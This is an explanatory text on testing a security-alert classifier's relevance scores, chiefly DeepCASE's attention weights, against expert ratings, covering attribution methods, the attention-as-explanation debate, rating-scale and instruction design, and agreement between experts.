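# Checking a classifier's explanations against expert relevance ratings, and validating agreement between the experts

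## What is compared: a flagged alert, its context and two sets of relevance scores

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories, for instance network alerts into "attack" and "not an attack". Some classifiers also consider the events before a case and score each one by how much it mattered. Developers offer these scores to users as an explanation of the verdict. One way to test such an explanation is to have an expert score the same events and measure how close the two sets of scores are. A second expert then scores some of the same cases, to check whether the first expert's scores are more than one person's opinion. Agreement between the experts shows that their scores are consistent but not that they are correct, because two people with the same training can make the same mistake.

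The main example comes from computer security. In *On the Effect of Ruleset Tuning and Data Imbalance*, Teuwen, Baggen and colleagues (2025) ran this check on alerts from an educational institution's network.

### Alerts, false alarms and context

A security operations centre is the team that watches an organisation's computers and network for attacks and responds to them. Much of its work starts with intrusion detection systems, which compare traffic or activity with a set of rules and raise an alert when a rule matches. Analysts then triage the alerts, deciding which deserve a closer look. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes three tiers of staff. The first does the initial triage, the second investigates and escalates incidents, and the third does forensics and searches for hidden threats.

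In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (2024), Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115 million alerts collected between 2018 and 2022 by the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. The network monitor there, where the security operations centre has nine members, raised between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. About 0.01% of all alerts were related to a successful attack. At least 27% recorded failed attacks, and 49% were "benign triggers", meaning that the rule matched correctly but the organisation had a legitimate reason for the activity. For example, an alert about an outdated version of Java is a benign trigger if the organisation deliberately keeps that version to support an old system.

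Better detectors help less than one might expect, because attacks are so rare. Ndichu and colleagues trace this point to work by the computer scientist Stefan Axelsson on the base-rate fallacy, and some made-up figures show how it works. Suppose that 100 events in a million belong to attacks, and that a detector catches all 100 while wrongly flagging just 1% of the harmless ones. It then raises 9,999 false alarms next to the 100 real ones, so about 99 alarms in 100 are false. Analysts who work through such a queue start to miss real attacks, a condition known as alert fatigue, which Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) examine in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*

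How an analyst interprets an alert often depends on what happened earlier on the same machine. *DEEPCASE* (Van Ede, Aghakhani and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a phishing email that leads its reader to a harmful download. Four alerts may follow: a link to a website with a recently registered address, a download from a server with an unverified certificate, a program in compressed ("packed") form, and regular short messages to an outside server. Each can have an innocent explanation: a new company has just launched its site, a developer has not finished setting up a test server, a software maker has packed a program to save space, or an application is checking for updates. All four in a row on one machine are more suspicious than any one of them alone.

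Some experimental evidence suggests that neighbouring alerts carry information. Uetz and colleagues used eight datasets to test five simple rules for ranking alerts. One rule uses only the severity level that the detection rule's writer assigned. The other four use the number, variety, rarity and regularity of surrounding or earlier alerts. Severity alone ranked a true alert above a false one about 72% of the time, compared with 50% for random ranking. Combining all five rules raised this to 92%. Most of the data came from testbeds, so the exact figures may not hold on working networks.

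A classifier needs a more precise definition of "beforehand" than an analyst does. Van Ede and colleagues define the context of an event as the most recent events before it on the same machine, up to a fixed number and within a fixed time. They used limits of ten events and one day. Each of these earlier events is a context event. A burst of routine alerts can push an important earlier event out of the list, and then neither the model nor an expert who sees only that list can score it.

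### From the model's scores to the second expert

The check starts with a flagged case, the item whose classification someone wants explained. Here, that is a security alert. The model has scored each context event. An expert reads the same alert and context events and scores each event for its relevance to the alert. The researchers use a formula to turn the two lists of scores into one number that measures how close they are, and they repeat this for many alerts. A second expert independently scores the events for some of those alerts, and the researchers compare the two experts' scores in the same way.

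Teuwen and colleagues followed this sequence with DeepCASE, the classifier that van Ede and colleagues built. An expert from a security operations centre scored every context event between 0 and 1, and a second expert from the same centre scored a random 11% of the cases. Both experts saw only the sequences of alert messages that DeepCASE received.

With only one expert, a poor match between the model's scores and the expert's is hard to interpret. The model's scores may be bad, the expert may have been careless, or the alert may have no single good set of ratings, so that any two competent people would rate it differently. If two experts differ from each other as much as the model differs from one of them, the poor match is weak evidence against the model.

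Good agreement between the experts has limits, as a field study of working analysts suggests. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, showed 12 analysts six real cases from their own centre and asked whether each was a true or a false alarm, and why. The analysts got 60 of 72 verdicts (83%) right, but only 22 of the 57 explanations that came with a correct verdict gave a valid account of the cause. In one case, involving developers whose traffic a firewall rule allowed, 11 of the 12 analysts correctly called a false alarm, but only one could say why.

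These analysts wrote free text, with about five minutes per case, and the researchers counted vague answers as failures. The analysts might have done better at scoring a ready-made list of events, which is an easier task. Still, the result makes it unsafe to assume that people who are right about an alert are also right about the reasons.

### Why researchers want the check

People who build explainable classifiers rarely test the explanations on the people who are supposed to use them. In *SoK*, a survey of explainable machine learning for computer security, Nadeem, Vos and colleagues (2022) reviewed more than 300 papers and classified 75 studies. Of these, 58% aimed to support the users of a model, such as analysts. Yet only 14% of the reviewed literature included a user study, and the median study had 8 participants. Nadeem and colleagues think this is partly because analysts' time is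 expensive, so researchers measure things that need no analyst, such as how closely an explanation reflects the model or how fast a method runs. Teuwen and colleagues cite the 14% figure as a reason for involving experts, and add that nobody had evaluated DeepCASE's explanations before.

The survey is several years old and covers only security. The share was even lower in a newer, much broader count. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched a large database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. They read the 253 whose titles or abstracts mentioned some kind of human testing and found that 128 had done it, or 0.7% of the total. The search must have missed papers that tested with people but did not mention it in the abstract, though Suh and colleagues point out that even a tenfold undercount would only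 bring the share to 7%.

They gave a paper no credit for testing with humans if it only compared a model's output with human labels. A comparison with expert ratings would get no credit either, which is reasonable because an expert who scores context events has not said whether the model's scores would help anyone decide about an alert. The advantage of the comparison is that the experts only have to score the events once. Researchers can then reuse those scores for every new version of the model, as long as the alerts and their context events stay the same.

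### The terms

An attribution is the relevance score that a model, or a method applied to it, gives to one context event. A relevance rating is the score that an expert gives to one context event for one flagged case. A relevance vector is the list of all scores from one source for one flagged case, in a fixed order. For example, an alert with five context events has a vector of five numbers from the model and another from each expert.

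Similarity is how close two relevance vectors are for one flagged case, while agreement is the extent to which raters give the same scores across a set of cases.

Ground truth means the reference answers against which someone scores something else. The evidence behind those answers varies greatly in strength. Yang and colleagues took their ground truth about attacks from forensic reports on 227 break-ins, which investigators wrote after examining logs, files and copies of the affected machines. Teuwen and colleagues used the first expert's relevance ratings as ground truth after judging that they matched the second expert's well enough, but no later investigation could establish whether a particular event deserved a rating of 0.5.

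Much of the dispute about expert ratings concerns the difference between an explanation's plausibility and its faithfulness. Plausibility is how well the explanation matches what people consider relevant, and faithfulness is how well it matches what the model relied on. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that researchers often blur the two. They illustrate the danger with a fictional text classifier that explains its output by highlighting random meaningful words when it is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon learn to distrust the punctuation and make better decisions as a result, even though the highlights are unrelated to how the system reached its output.

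Comparing an explanation with relevance ratings tests its plausibility rather than its faithfulness. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) describes resemblance to human highlights as a common measure of plausibility, and relevance ratings are highlights with numerical scores. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement should be kept out of tests of faithfulness altogether, because people who could judge whether an explanation fits the model would not need the explanation. Researchers can't observe a model's decision process directly, so they rely on indirect tests of faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the conclusions of these tests can vary from one task or model to the next.

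### An invented example

One small case is enough to show how the calculations work. A computer in an office connects to a server that belongs to a known attacker, and the intrusion detection system raises an alert. Five context events precede it on the same machine:

- a failed login, which may be a mistyped password or someone guessing;
- a program download;
- a self-signed certificate, meaning that a server vouched for its own identity and no outside authority confirmed it;
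- an unapproved DNS server, meaning that the machine looked up internet addresses in a directory that the organisation does not allow;
- a software-update check, in which an application asks its maker for a newer version.

Two experts and a model score these events as follows. All the numbers are invented.

| Context event | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed login | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
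| Program download | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Self-signed certificate | 0.5 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Unapproved DNS server | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Software-update check | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

Each column, read from top to bottom, is a relevance vector: (0, 1, 0.5, 0, 0) for expert 1, (0, 1, 1, 0, 0) for expert 2 and (0.1, 0.5, 0.1, 0.2, 0.1) for the model.

Both experts seem to think that someone downloaded a harmful program from a dubious server and that the program then contacted its owner. They differ only on the certificate, which expert 1 considers half as important as the download and expert 2 considers just as important. The model also scores the download highest, but it gives its second-highest score to the DNS server, which both experts scored 0. It gives the certificate no more weight than the failed login or the update check.

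The scales also differ. The model's five scores add up to 1, so a higher score for one event leaves less for the others. The experts could have given every event a 1. The model's 0.5 for the download is therefore half of the total relevance it assigned, while expert 1's 0.5 for the certificate means "moderately relevant". A similarity measure should not score the model lower because of this difference.

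The 0.2 for the DNS server has several possible explanations, and the three vectors would look the same under each. Harmful programs do sometimes change a machine's DNS settings, so the model may have picked up a real sign of the attack that both experts overlooked. The model may instead have learned an accidental pattern in its training data, in which case the score is faithful and the problem is in the model. Or the score may not reflect what the model relied on.

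## Getting relevance scores out of the model

DeepCASE's relevance scores come from a neural network that learns to predict each alert from the events before it. This affects what we can conclude from comparing the scores with an expert's ratings.

### How DeepCASE calculates its scores

The input is the alert's context, which van Ede and colleagues limited to ten events and one day. If there are fewer than ten events, DeepCASE fills the empty places with a dummy entry, "NO CONTEXT". The network receives only the type of each event, such as "self-signed certificate", as a list of numbers with a 1 in that type's place and 0 everywhere else.

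A recurrent network, which reads a sequence item by item while keeping a running summary, turns the context into 128 numbers. A second part of the model converts this summary into one number per event. The softmax function then produces the attention weights by making these event numbers positive and scaling them to add up to 1.

The third part, the event decoder, multiplies each event's list by its weight, adds the lists together and predicts which type of event comes next:

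p = softmax(ReLU(W(α₁x₁ + … + α₁₀x₁₀) + b))

Here xᵢ is the list for event i, αᵢ is its attention weight, W and b are numbers the model learns in training, and ReLU replaces negative values with 0. The output p contains a probability for every event type.

Training needs no human labels. The model takes a context, predicts the next event and adjusts its parameters according to what actually came next. Van Ede and colleagues already know which alert occurred, so they use the model for the weights it gives to events in the context rather than for its prediction. They reason that the model can predict well only if it gives more weight to the informative events.

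When the model gives the actual alert a low probability, its weights explain that alert poorly. Van Ede and colleagues therefore added a step called the attention query. It freezes the event decoder and adjusts the weights in 100 small steps to raise the probability of the alert that occurred. If the probability reaches 0.2, DeepCASE keeps the new weights; otherwise, it passes the alert to a person. In the main dataset, the query raised the share of alerts that reached this threshold from 86.11% to 92.21%.

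DeepCASE then adds up the weights of all events of the same type and compares the resulting vector with those of other alerts using the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences. In the invented example, the model's vector is (0.1, 0.5, 0.1, 0.2, 0.1). If a second alert has the vector (0.1, 0.45, 0.1, 0.25, 0.1), the distance between them is 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.1, the limit that van Ede and colleagues set for neighbours. Because both vectors add up to 1, neighbours can place at most 5% of the weight differently.

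A clustering algorithm groups neighbouring alerts into clusters of at least five. Security staff inspect a sample of alerts from each cluster (ten in the evaluation) and label the whole cluster with the highest risk they find. A new alert that falls close enough to a labelled cluster automatically gets that cluster's label.

Teuwen and colleagues tuned these DeepCASE settings to their own data. The best distance limits were between 0.75 and 1, which allowed neighbours to differ in up to half of their weight. The best contexts had 10 to 20 events and reached back as far as a month.

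### The original results

Van Ede and colleagues tested DeepCASE on 10.5 million security events collected from 20 organisations over five months. They used the first month to build and label 1,642 clusters. In the following months, DeepCASE labelled 86.72% of events automatically, and 91.47% of those labels were correct. It would have reduced the number of events staff had to inspect by 90.53%.

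Most of the errors overstated the risk. DeepCASE understated it for only 47 events, which van Ede and colleagues report as less than 0.001% of cases. That percentage is so low partly because most of the roughly 6.1 million labelled events were purely informational, the lowest category, so their risk could not be understated. Among the roughly 699,000 events that carried some risk, the share was about 0.007%, which is still very low.

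All of this concerns the labels. A system can sort alerts well and still give poor reasons for its sorting.

### What the weights mean in a comparison

The attention weights explain the prediction of the next event but don't directly explain the label "attack". They influence the label by determining which cluster an alert joins, but the label comes from the people who inspected that cluster. If a software-update check nearly always comes just before a certain harmless alert, it is an excellent predictor and may get a high weight. An expert looking for signs of an attack would rate the same check 0, and this difference wouldn't mean that either score was wrong.

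An expert can also give every event a 0 when nothing in the context matters, but DeepCASE's weights have to add up to 1. With ten irrelevant events, the most neutral result DeepCASE can produce is 0.1 for each. Teuwen and colleagues report that their experts struggled most with this situation, because it was unclear what the attention meant when no event was relevant.

When a context is short, the model can put weight on the dummy entries that fill the empty places instead of on real events. Van Ede and colleagues describe a harmless cluster of alerts about programs that identify themselves to websites in an unusual way. On average, 47.95% of the weight there went to the dummy entry "NO CONTEXT" and 42.70% to an unusual pattern in how a program sets up encrypted connections. Experts can't rate dummy entries because they don't represent events, so researchers need to decide beforehand whether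 to drop them and rescale the remaining weights to add up to 1. In this example, doing so raises the encryption event's share from 43% to about 82%.

Adding up the weights by event type also discards the order of events. In another example from van Ede and colleagues, three of the ten events in the context are "beaconing activity", meaning regular short messages to an outside server. The beaconing events have weights of 0.2564, 0.3336 and 0.3769, for a total of 0.9669. Four logins to a cryptocurrency mining pool have a total weight of 0.019. The final vector shows that beaconing received most of the weight, but not whether it came before or after the logins.

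Even moving weight between the three beaconing events leaves the decoder's prediction unchanged, because events of the same type have identical lists in the formula above. Comparing experts with DeepCASE by event type therefore makes more sense than comparing them event by event, but it requires a rule for combining the expert's ratings too. If researchers add the ratings up, four events rated 0.25 count as much as one event rated 1.

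DeepCASE rejects some alerts, leaving them without an automatic label. Teuwen and colleagues list three reasons for rejection: the prediction was too uncertain, the context contained an event type absent from the training data, or the vector was too far from every cluster. In their unfiltered data, DeepCASE rejected nearly all alerts that belonged to real incidents. A rejected alert may still have attention weights, but there is no verdict for them to explain. Leaving out rejected alerts could make the explanations look better than they are, because the remaining alerts were easier for the model. Researchers should at least report results for rejected alerts separately from the rest.

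### The dispute over attention

Van Ede and colleagues knew that attention was a controversial form of explanation. They thought the main criticism was that in language models such as BERT, each weight applies to a complicated mixture of inputs. DeepCASE, by contrast, multiplies each weight by the list for one event, which they describe as a direct mapping. They add that the weights worked well for matching and filtering alerts.

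The criticism goes back to *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019). Jain and Wallace mostly studied recurrent networks, the family to which DeepCASE belongs. They first checked whether attention agreed with other measures of a word's importance, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The average tau between attention and a gradient-based measure ranged from −0.02 to 0.49 across their datasets.

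They repeated the test with simpler models that process each word without mixing in its neighbours, and the average tau was between 0.50 and 0.79. This supports the idea of a direct mapping, because attention agrees much better with gradients when each weight applies to a single input. DeepCASE, however, is a hybrid. Its decoder applies the weights to separate events, but the network that produces the weights computes them from the whole context.

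A direct mapping doesn't solve the problem Jain and Wallace found in their other experiment, in which they changed only the attention weights. In one negative film review, the model had put much of its attention on the word "waste", but a very different set of weights, concentrated on "was", gave practically the same prediction. They found such alternatives for many texts, but not all. When a model had recognised diabetes in a patient's records, for example, changing the weights usually changed the prediction.

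Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the first experiment but objected to the second. They argued that a model learns to compute its attention weights jointly with the rest of its parameters, so setting weights by hand for each text separately reveals little about the model. They also pointed out that an explanation can be valid without being the only one.

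Their first objection is a problem for DeepCASE. For each alert, the attention query also overrides the weights that the network computed, to try to get a desired output. The adjusted weights describe what would have produced the right prediction, and several sets might do so. In DeepCASE's favour, the clustering uses these adjusted weights, so they do affect the final label.

Wiegreffe and Pinter trained complete models to make the same predictions with different attention weights. They succeeded on some tasks, though the weights differed less than in Jain and Wallace's experiment. They then used the weights in a simple model that processed each word in isolation. On the diabetes task, this model scored 0.753 out of 1 with the original weights, 0.503 with the alternative ones and 0.404 with equal weights. The original weights evidently contained useful information about the words.

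"Attention Is Not Not Explanation" also proposes a simple preliminary check: give all inputs the same attention weight and see whether the model performs worse. On two news datasets, performance barely dropped, so the paper argues that attention can't explain the model's predictions there because the model doesn't need it.

Van Ede and colleagues ran much the same check on DeepCASE, for a different purpose. Replacing the learned weights with equal ones reduced the share of events the system labelled automatically from 86.72% to 80.59%, but barely changed its accuracy, which went from 91.47% to 91.25%. On a second dataset, of system logs, equal weights covered slightly more sequences than learned weights (98.82% compared with 96.43%). These results are weak support for reading much into the exact weights.

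Later work has not resolved the dispute. *Attention cannot be an Explanation* (2022) reports experiments on whether attention helps people understand a model, and concludes that it can't serve as an explanation. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) notes that the two original papers relied mainly on experiments, and cites later work in which the answer depends on the task. Wiegreffe and Pinter thought the answer depended on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one. Expert ratings test only plausibility, so a close match between them and attention would not settle the dispute.

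### Deletion, gradients and Shapley values

Attention is only one source of relevance scores. The simplest alternative is to delete one event, run the model again and record how much the output changes. Researchers have to choose how to delete the event. They could put a dummy entry in its place, or close the gap and let an older event move into the context.

A gradient measures how quickly the output changes when an input changes by a tiny amount. Jain and Wallace took the absolute value of the gradient for each word in the text. Gradients are fast to compute, but they only describe how the model behaves near the current input. If the model is already almost certain, the gradient can be close to 0 even for an event that made it certain.

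Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. Imagine adding the context events one at a time and noting how much each one changes the output when it arrives. An event's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders. For n events, the formula is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every group S of events that excludes event i, |S| is the number of events in the group, and v(S) is the model's output when only that group is present. Ten events form 1,024 groups, so an exact calculation is feasible for DeepCASE's usual context. With twenty events there are more than a million, and researchers would probably have to estimate the values from a sample.

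Deletion scores and Shapley values can differ for the same alert, as an invented example shows. Suppose that a model gives the alert a 0.9 probability of being an attack if the input includes the program download, the self-signed certificate, or both, and 0.1 if it includes neither. Deleting one event while keeping the other leaves the probability at 0.9, so each event gets a deletion score of 0. Shapley values average each event's contribution over both orders in which the events can be added. The first event added contributes 0.8 and the second contributes 0, so each averages 0.4. An expert who rated both events 1 would seem to agree with the model under Shapley values and contradict it under deletion.

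With deletion and Shapley values, researchers can also choose which output to explain. For example, they could remove an event and check whether DeepCASE moves the alert to a cluster with a different label. This comes closer to answering "why is this an attack?" than the attention weights do. Ordinary gradients won't work here because labels are discrete categories and don't change smoothly.

### Choosing the method before asking the experts

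Such disagreements are common in practice. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, and 21 of them had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. They then compared six methods. Four are based on gradients, and the other two, LIME and KernelSHAP, measure how the output changes when the inputs are altered.

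The methods disagreed severely on a recurrent network that sorted news texts by topic. For most pairs of methods, fewer than 10% of the 11 most important words appeared at the same rank in both lists. The methods also disagreed on a neural network with only seven inputs, which predicted whether a risk-scoring program had rated a defendant as high or low risk. Of the 15 pairs of methods, 10 ranked the inputs in partly opposite order for multiple defendants. But LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely on images, with a rank correlation of 0.90, so the amount of disagreement varies with the data and the methods. *Order in the Court* (2021) included attention in a similar comparison, and the methods' rankings diverged there too.

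Much of this disagreement comes from differences in how methods define importance. *GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreement between comparable methods to how they treat missing inputs and how they divide credit among inputs that act together. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that it usually makes no sense to ask which of two conflicting explanations is correct, since each method has its own definition of importance. They want researchers to report those definitions along with the scores.

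The explanation also depends on the type of model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared pairs of models of different types that had made the same prediction. In 76.8% of the pairs, the three most important inputs were not the same. Retraining a single type of model can also change its explanations. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained the same network from eight random starting points. The attention hardly changed on one dataset, but on another it varied widely for one of the two classes.

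Disagreement between methods can be useful to someone exploring a model, and *XALIGN* (2026) treats it as a source of insight into the model's behaviour. In a test against expert ratings, however, it is a risk, because researchers could try several methods and report the one that happens to match best. Suppose five methods are all uninformative and each has a 10% chance of reaching a "good" match by luck. If their results are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

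Researchers should therefore choose the trained model, the output to explain and the attribution method before they consult the experts. The experts' instructions also depend on these choices. Rating which events made the next alert likely is a different task from rating which events point to an attack.

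## Asking experts which events matter

Before experts rate the events in an alert's context, researchers have to tell them what "relevant" means. They also have to choose a rating scale, whether to ask about single events or types of event, and how much of the case to show. Each choice can change the ratings and therefore the test result.

### Wording the question

The most direct wording is "How relevant is this event to whether the alert is an attack?" Experts then judge the case rather than describe anyone's thinking, so two experts who answer differently disagree about the case. This wording suits attributions that explain the label "attack", but it suits DeepCASE's attention weights less well because they reflect which events helped to predict the next alert.

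The wording doesn't make clear, though, whether an event counts as relevant if it suggests that the alert is harmless. In the invented example, both experts gave the software-update check a 0. A third expert might think that the downloaded program was the update, and give the check a 1 as the best evidence against an attack. All three would have followed the instructions. Asking which events "make an attack more likely" removes the ambiguity, and researchers who also want evidence for a harmless explanation can ask for it separately.

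Another option is to ask, "How relevant was this event to your decision?" This is the better question for studying how analysts work. But two experts can reach the same verdict for different reasons without either being wrong, so low agreement would be weak evidence that their ratings are poor. *Fine-Grained Perspectives* (2026), which modelled the labels and explanations of individual annotators, concludes that identical labels don't imply identical reasoning, though its data came from only a few annotators. Experts may also report their own reasons poorly, as the analysts in Moosmann and colleagues' study often did.

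The third option is to ask "What should the model have used?" Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022) asked something close to this in *An Interpretability Evaluation Benchmark for Pre-trained Language Models*. Their annotators saw a sentence with a missing word, together with the right answer, and marked the words needed to predict it, relying on their intuition about how the model decides. Teuwen and colleagues described their expert's task as manually replicating DeepCASE's explanation, so their expert was also answering a question about the model. The answers may help developers find what a model has missed. But the expert has to guess what a neural network can learn from a list of event names, which most security analysts have no particular reason to know.

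The first wording is probably the safest for testing an explanation of the label "attack", as long as the question covers only evidence of an attack.

### An experiment on annotators and instructions

Small changes in wording can matter more than one would expect. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, tested this with 100 sentences from film reviews and 100 multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. They gave annotators the right answer and asked them to mark every word that was important for it. Three people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, marked each text.

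They first varied who did the marking, selecting workers by approval rate, the share of their past jobs that clients had approved. Among workers with a rate above 80%, about 17% of the answers to the multiple-choice task had no marked words, even though the instructions warned that Chiang and Lee would reject such answers. Among those with a rate above 95%, the figure was about 1.7%. But some workers at every level, and some with the marketplace's "Master" qualification, did careless work, such as marking only the first word or picking words at random. Chiang and Lee eventually chose reliable workers by hand, using ten trial tasks.

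Professional analysts are less likely to click at random than anonymous workers paid eight cents per text, but their performance on a few trial cases is better evidence of care than their job title.

The chosen workers then marked the same texts under seven sets of instructions. Four were vague and asked for "words" or "parts" that "support" the answer or are "critical for predicting" it. Two added examples with either short or long passages marked. The last told workers to mark a word if removing it would lower their confidence in the answer.

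Workers marked the fewest words under the removal test. On the film reviews, they marked 21% of the words, compared with 29% to 45% under the other instructions, and also agreed with each other most. The examples changed how much workers marked but did not make them agree more. Most of the patterns in agreement did not carry over to the multiple-choice questions. Agreement was generally higher on those questions, and Chiang and Lee suggest this is because people share common sense more than taste in films.

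They then compared the markings with five attribution methods, all applied to the same model. The first uses plain gradients. Smooth Gradient averages the gradients over slightly altered copies of the input, and Integrated Gradients adds them up along a path from an empty input to the real one. Occlusion is the deletion method from the previous section, except that it replaces the word with a dummy entry. LIME fits a simple model to the original model's outputs for many altered inputs. The scores below are averages of Cohen's kappa for the film reviews. Kappa measures agreement and is 1 for identical markings and about 0 for chance-level agreement.

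| Method | "Supports the sentiment" | "Removing it lowers your confidence" | Examples with long passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| Smooth Gradient | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| Occlusion | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| LIME | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.27 |

Integrated Gradients ranked first under the removal test but third under the other two instructions in the table, even though the model and texts were the same. A researcher could therefore have made it rank first just by choosing the removal test.

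Chiang and Lee turned the methods' scores into yes/no markings by taking as many of the top-scoring words as the three workers had marked on average. When the workers marked fewer words, the model explanations were therefore shorter too, which may account for some of the differences in these numbers. Many of the differences are also only a few hundredths, on 100 short texts, though the 0.13 swing for Integrated Gradients is harder to dismiss.

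When people applied the removal test, occlusion's score rose slightly but remained far below those of the gradient methods, even though occlusion and the test are both based on the effect of removing a word.

The removal test also shares a weakness with deletion. If an expert thinks that the program download and the self-signed certificate would each be enough to suspect an attack, both get a 0. Shen and colleagues avoided part of this problem by requiring the marked words to be sufficient, meaning that a person could find the answer from them alone, and compact, meaning that none was superfluous. Marking neither the download nor the certificate would fail the first criterion and marking both would fail the second, but experts would still need a rule for events that can stand in for each other.

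Results also depend on the material, regardless of the instructions. *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (2024) compared human and model markings on several datasets and found the closest match on English film reviews. A good score on one kind of text or alert is therefore weak evidence of a good score on another.

### Choosing a scale

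A yes/no scale is quick, but it can hide real differences. In the invented example, both experts would tick the download and the certificate, which would hide their disagreement about the certificate. The model's scores would also need to be converted to yes or no. Taking its top two events gives the download and the DNS server, but loses the fact that one scored 0.5 and the other only 0.2.

Experts also differ in how relevant an event must be before they mark it "yes". *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) compared keeping every word that any annotator marked in hateful text with keeping only the words that all of them marked. It favors collecting several people's views because a single annotator may be too strict. With many annotators, averaging yes/no markings can give a graded score, so an item that seven out of ten people mark gets 0.7. With two experts, the only possible scores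 are 0, 0.5 and 1, and 0.5 means that the experts disagreed, not that the event was moderately relevant.

Experts who rank events don't have to choose numbers, but a ranking doesn't show how much more relevant one event is than another. Unless the instructions allow ties, experts also have to order events they consider equally relevant. Expert 1 considered three of the five events irrelevant and would have to order those three arbitrarily.

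Sharing out 100 points among the events comes closest to the model's weights, which also have a fixed total. Expert 1's ratings would become 67 points for the download and 33 for the certificate, and expert 2 would give each event 50. But the shares don't show how much the events matter, because two events would get 50 points each whether both barely matter or both are decisive.

Separate ratings from 0 to 1 keep this information, and researchers can convert them into shares later but can't recover them from shares. However, nobody knows what distinguishes 0.6 from 0.7, so it is better to offer a few levels and describe each one in words. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025) used five such levels, from "impossible" to "very likely", to rate how plausible an answer is.

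### Single events or types of event

If experts rate individual events, they can rate two events of the same type differently. For example, they may rate a failed login one minute before the alert as relevant and one from the previous day as irrelevant.

But sometimes events are relevant only as a group. One failed login is probably a typing mistake, while forty in a minute look like someone guessing passwords. Rating by type handles this case better. The ratings can also be compared with DeepCASE's totals by type without a rule for combining each expert's ratings, and experts have fewer ratings to give when a context holds several events of the same type.

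For DeepCASE, event types are a better unit to rate than single events, provided that the form also gives the number of events of each type and their times. If a model scores each event separately and uses their order, experts should rate single events. The form should enforce the unit, rather than rely on instructions. When Chiang and Lee asked people to mark "parts" instead of "words", they did not mark longer stretches of text, presumably because they saw no difference.

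### What the expert gets to see

The case file for an alert may include recorded network traffic, files from the machine and the report of a later investigation. Teuwen and colleagues gave their experts only the input that DeepCASE receives, though the experts could still draw on their experience to interpret it.

This restriction makes the comparison fairer. An expert with the full file might find out that the download was a routine installation and rate it 0, even though the model's input contained no sign of this. The mismatch would come from missing data, and the explanation might still be a good summary of the evidence in the input. The drawback is that the expert's ratings are educated guesses about what happened.

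Researchers with the resources could collect both ratings by having the expert rate the events from the list alone, then open the file and rate them again. A large change between the two ratings means the model's input leaves out something important, which is useful to know but is not a fault in the attribution method.

Researchers also have to decide whether to show the experts a verdict. Chiang and Lee told their annotators the right answer, but they had picked texts where it was obvious. With alerts, the model may be wrong, and an expert who sees its verdict may look for reasons to support it. Asking for the expert's own verdict first is safer. The researchers can then analyze separately the alerts where the expert and the model disagree, since there is little point in checking whether they reached different conclusions for the same reasons.

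### When no event matters

Sometimes an alert is obviously an attack or obviously harmless, whatever happened before it. An expert should then rate every earlier event 0, which DeepCASE's weights can't express. These ratings also can't be converted into shares, because that would mean dividing by their total, which is 0.

The form should therefore include "None of these events matters" as a separate answer. Without it, a row of zeros could also mean that the expert skipped the case. Chiang and Lee rejected blank answers as careless, which was reasonable because they had chosen texts whose words made the answer clear. With alerts, the same rule would force experts to mark an event as relevant even when they thought none was.

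Dropping the blanks afterwards causes a different problem. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) counts a word as evidence if at least half of the annotators who marked any words marked that one. If two of three annotators leave a text blank, every word the third marked counts as evidence, even though the other two may have thought that no word stood out.

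A third answer, "I can't tell", is also useful, because an expert who doesn't understand an event shouldn't have to rate it 0. The analysis should count the "none" cases separately and check how the model distributed its weights in them. Equal weights are the model's closest equivalent to "none", while a weight of 0.9 on one event is a clear disagreement with the expert.

### Rating before seeing the model's scores

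People are influenced by what they see first, so showing experts the model's scores and asking whether they look right could bias their answers, although it would be quicker.

In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) observed three researchers judge machine-written descriptions of features, which are patterns inside a language model that respond to certain kinds of text. For each feature, the researchers could see texts that activate it and a summary of what three language models had written about it. Two always looked at the texts first and formed their own idea of the feature. The third read the summaries first and later had to reverse three labels.

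In one of these cases, the summary was "missing". The researcher searched the texts for that idea, found few matches and rejected the description. A closer look showed that the description was right, because the texts expressed the same idea in other words, such as "citation omitted". The summary had made the researcher search too narrowly, whereas one might have expected it to make a bad explanation too easy to accept. Kim and colleagues recommend that people always look at the evidence first. Their support for this is thin, since it comes from three people who chose their own working order, but the advice takes almost no effort to follow.

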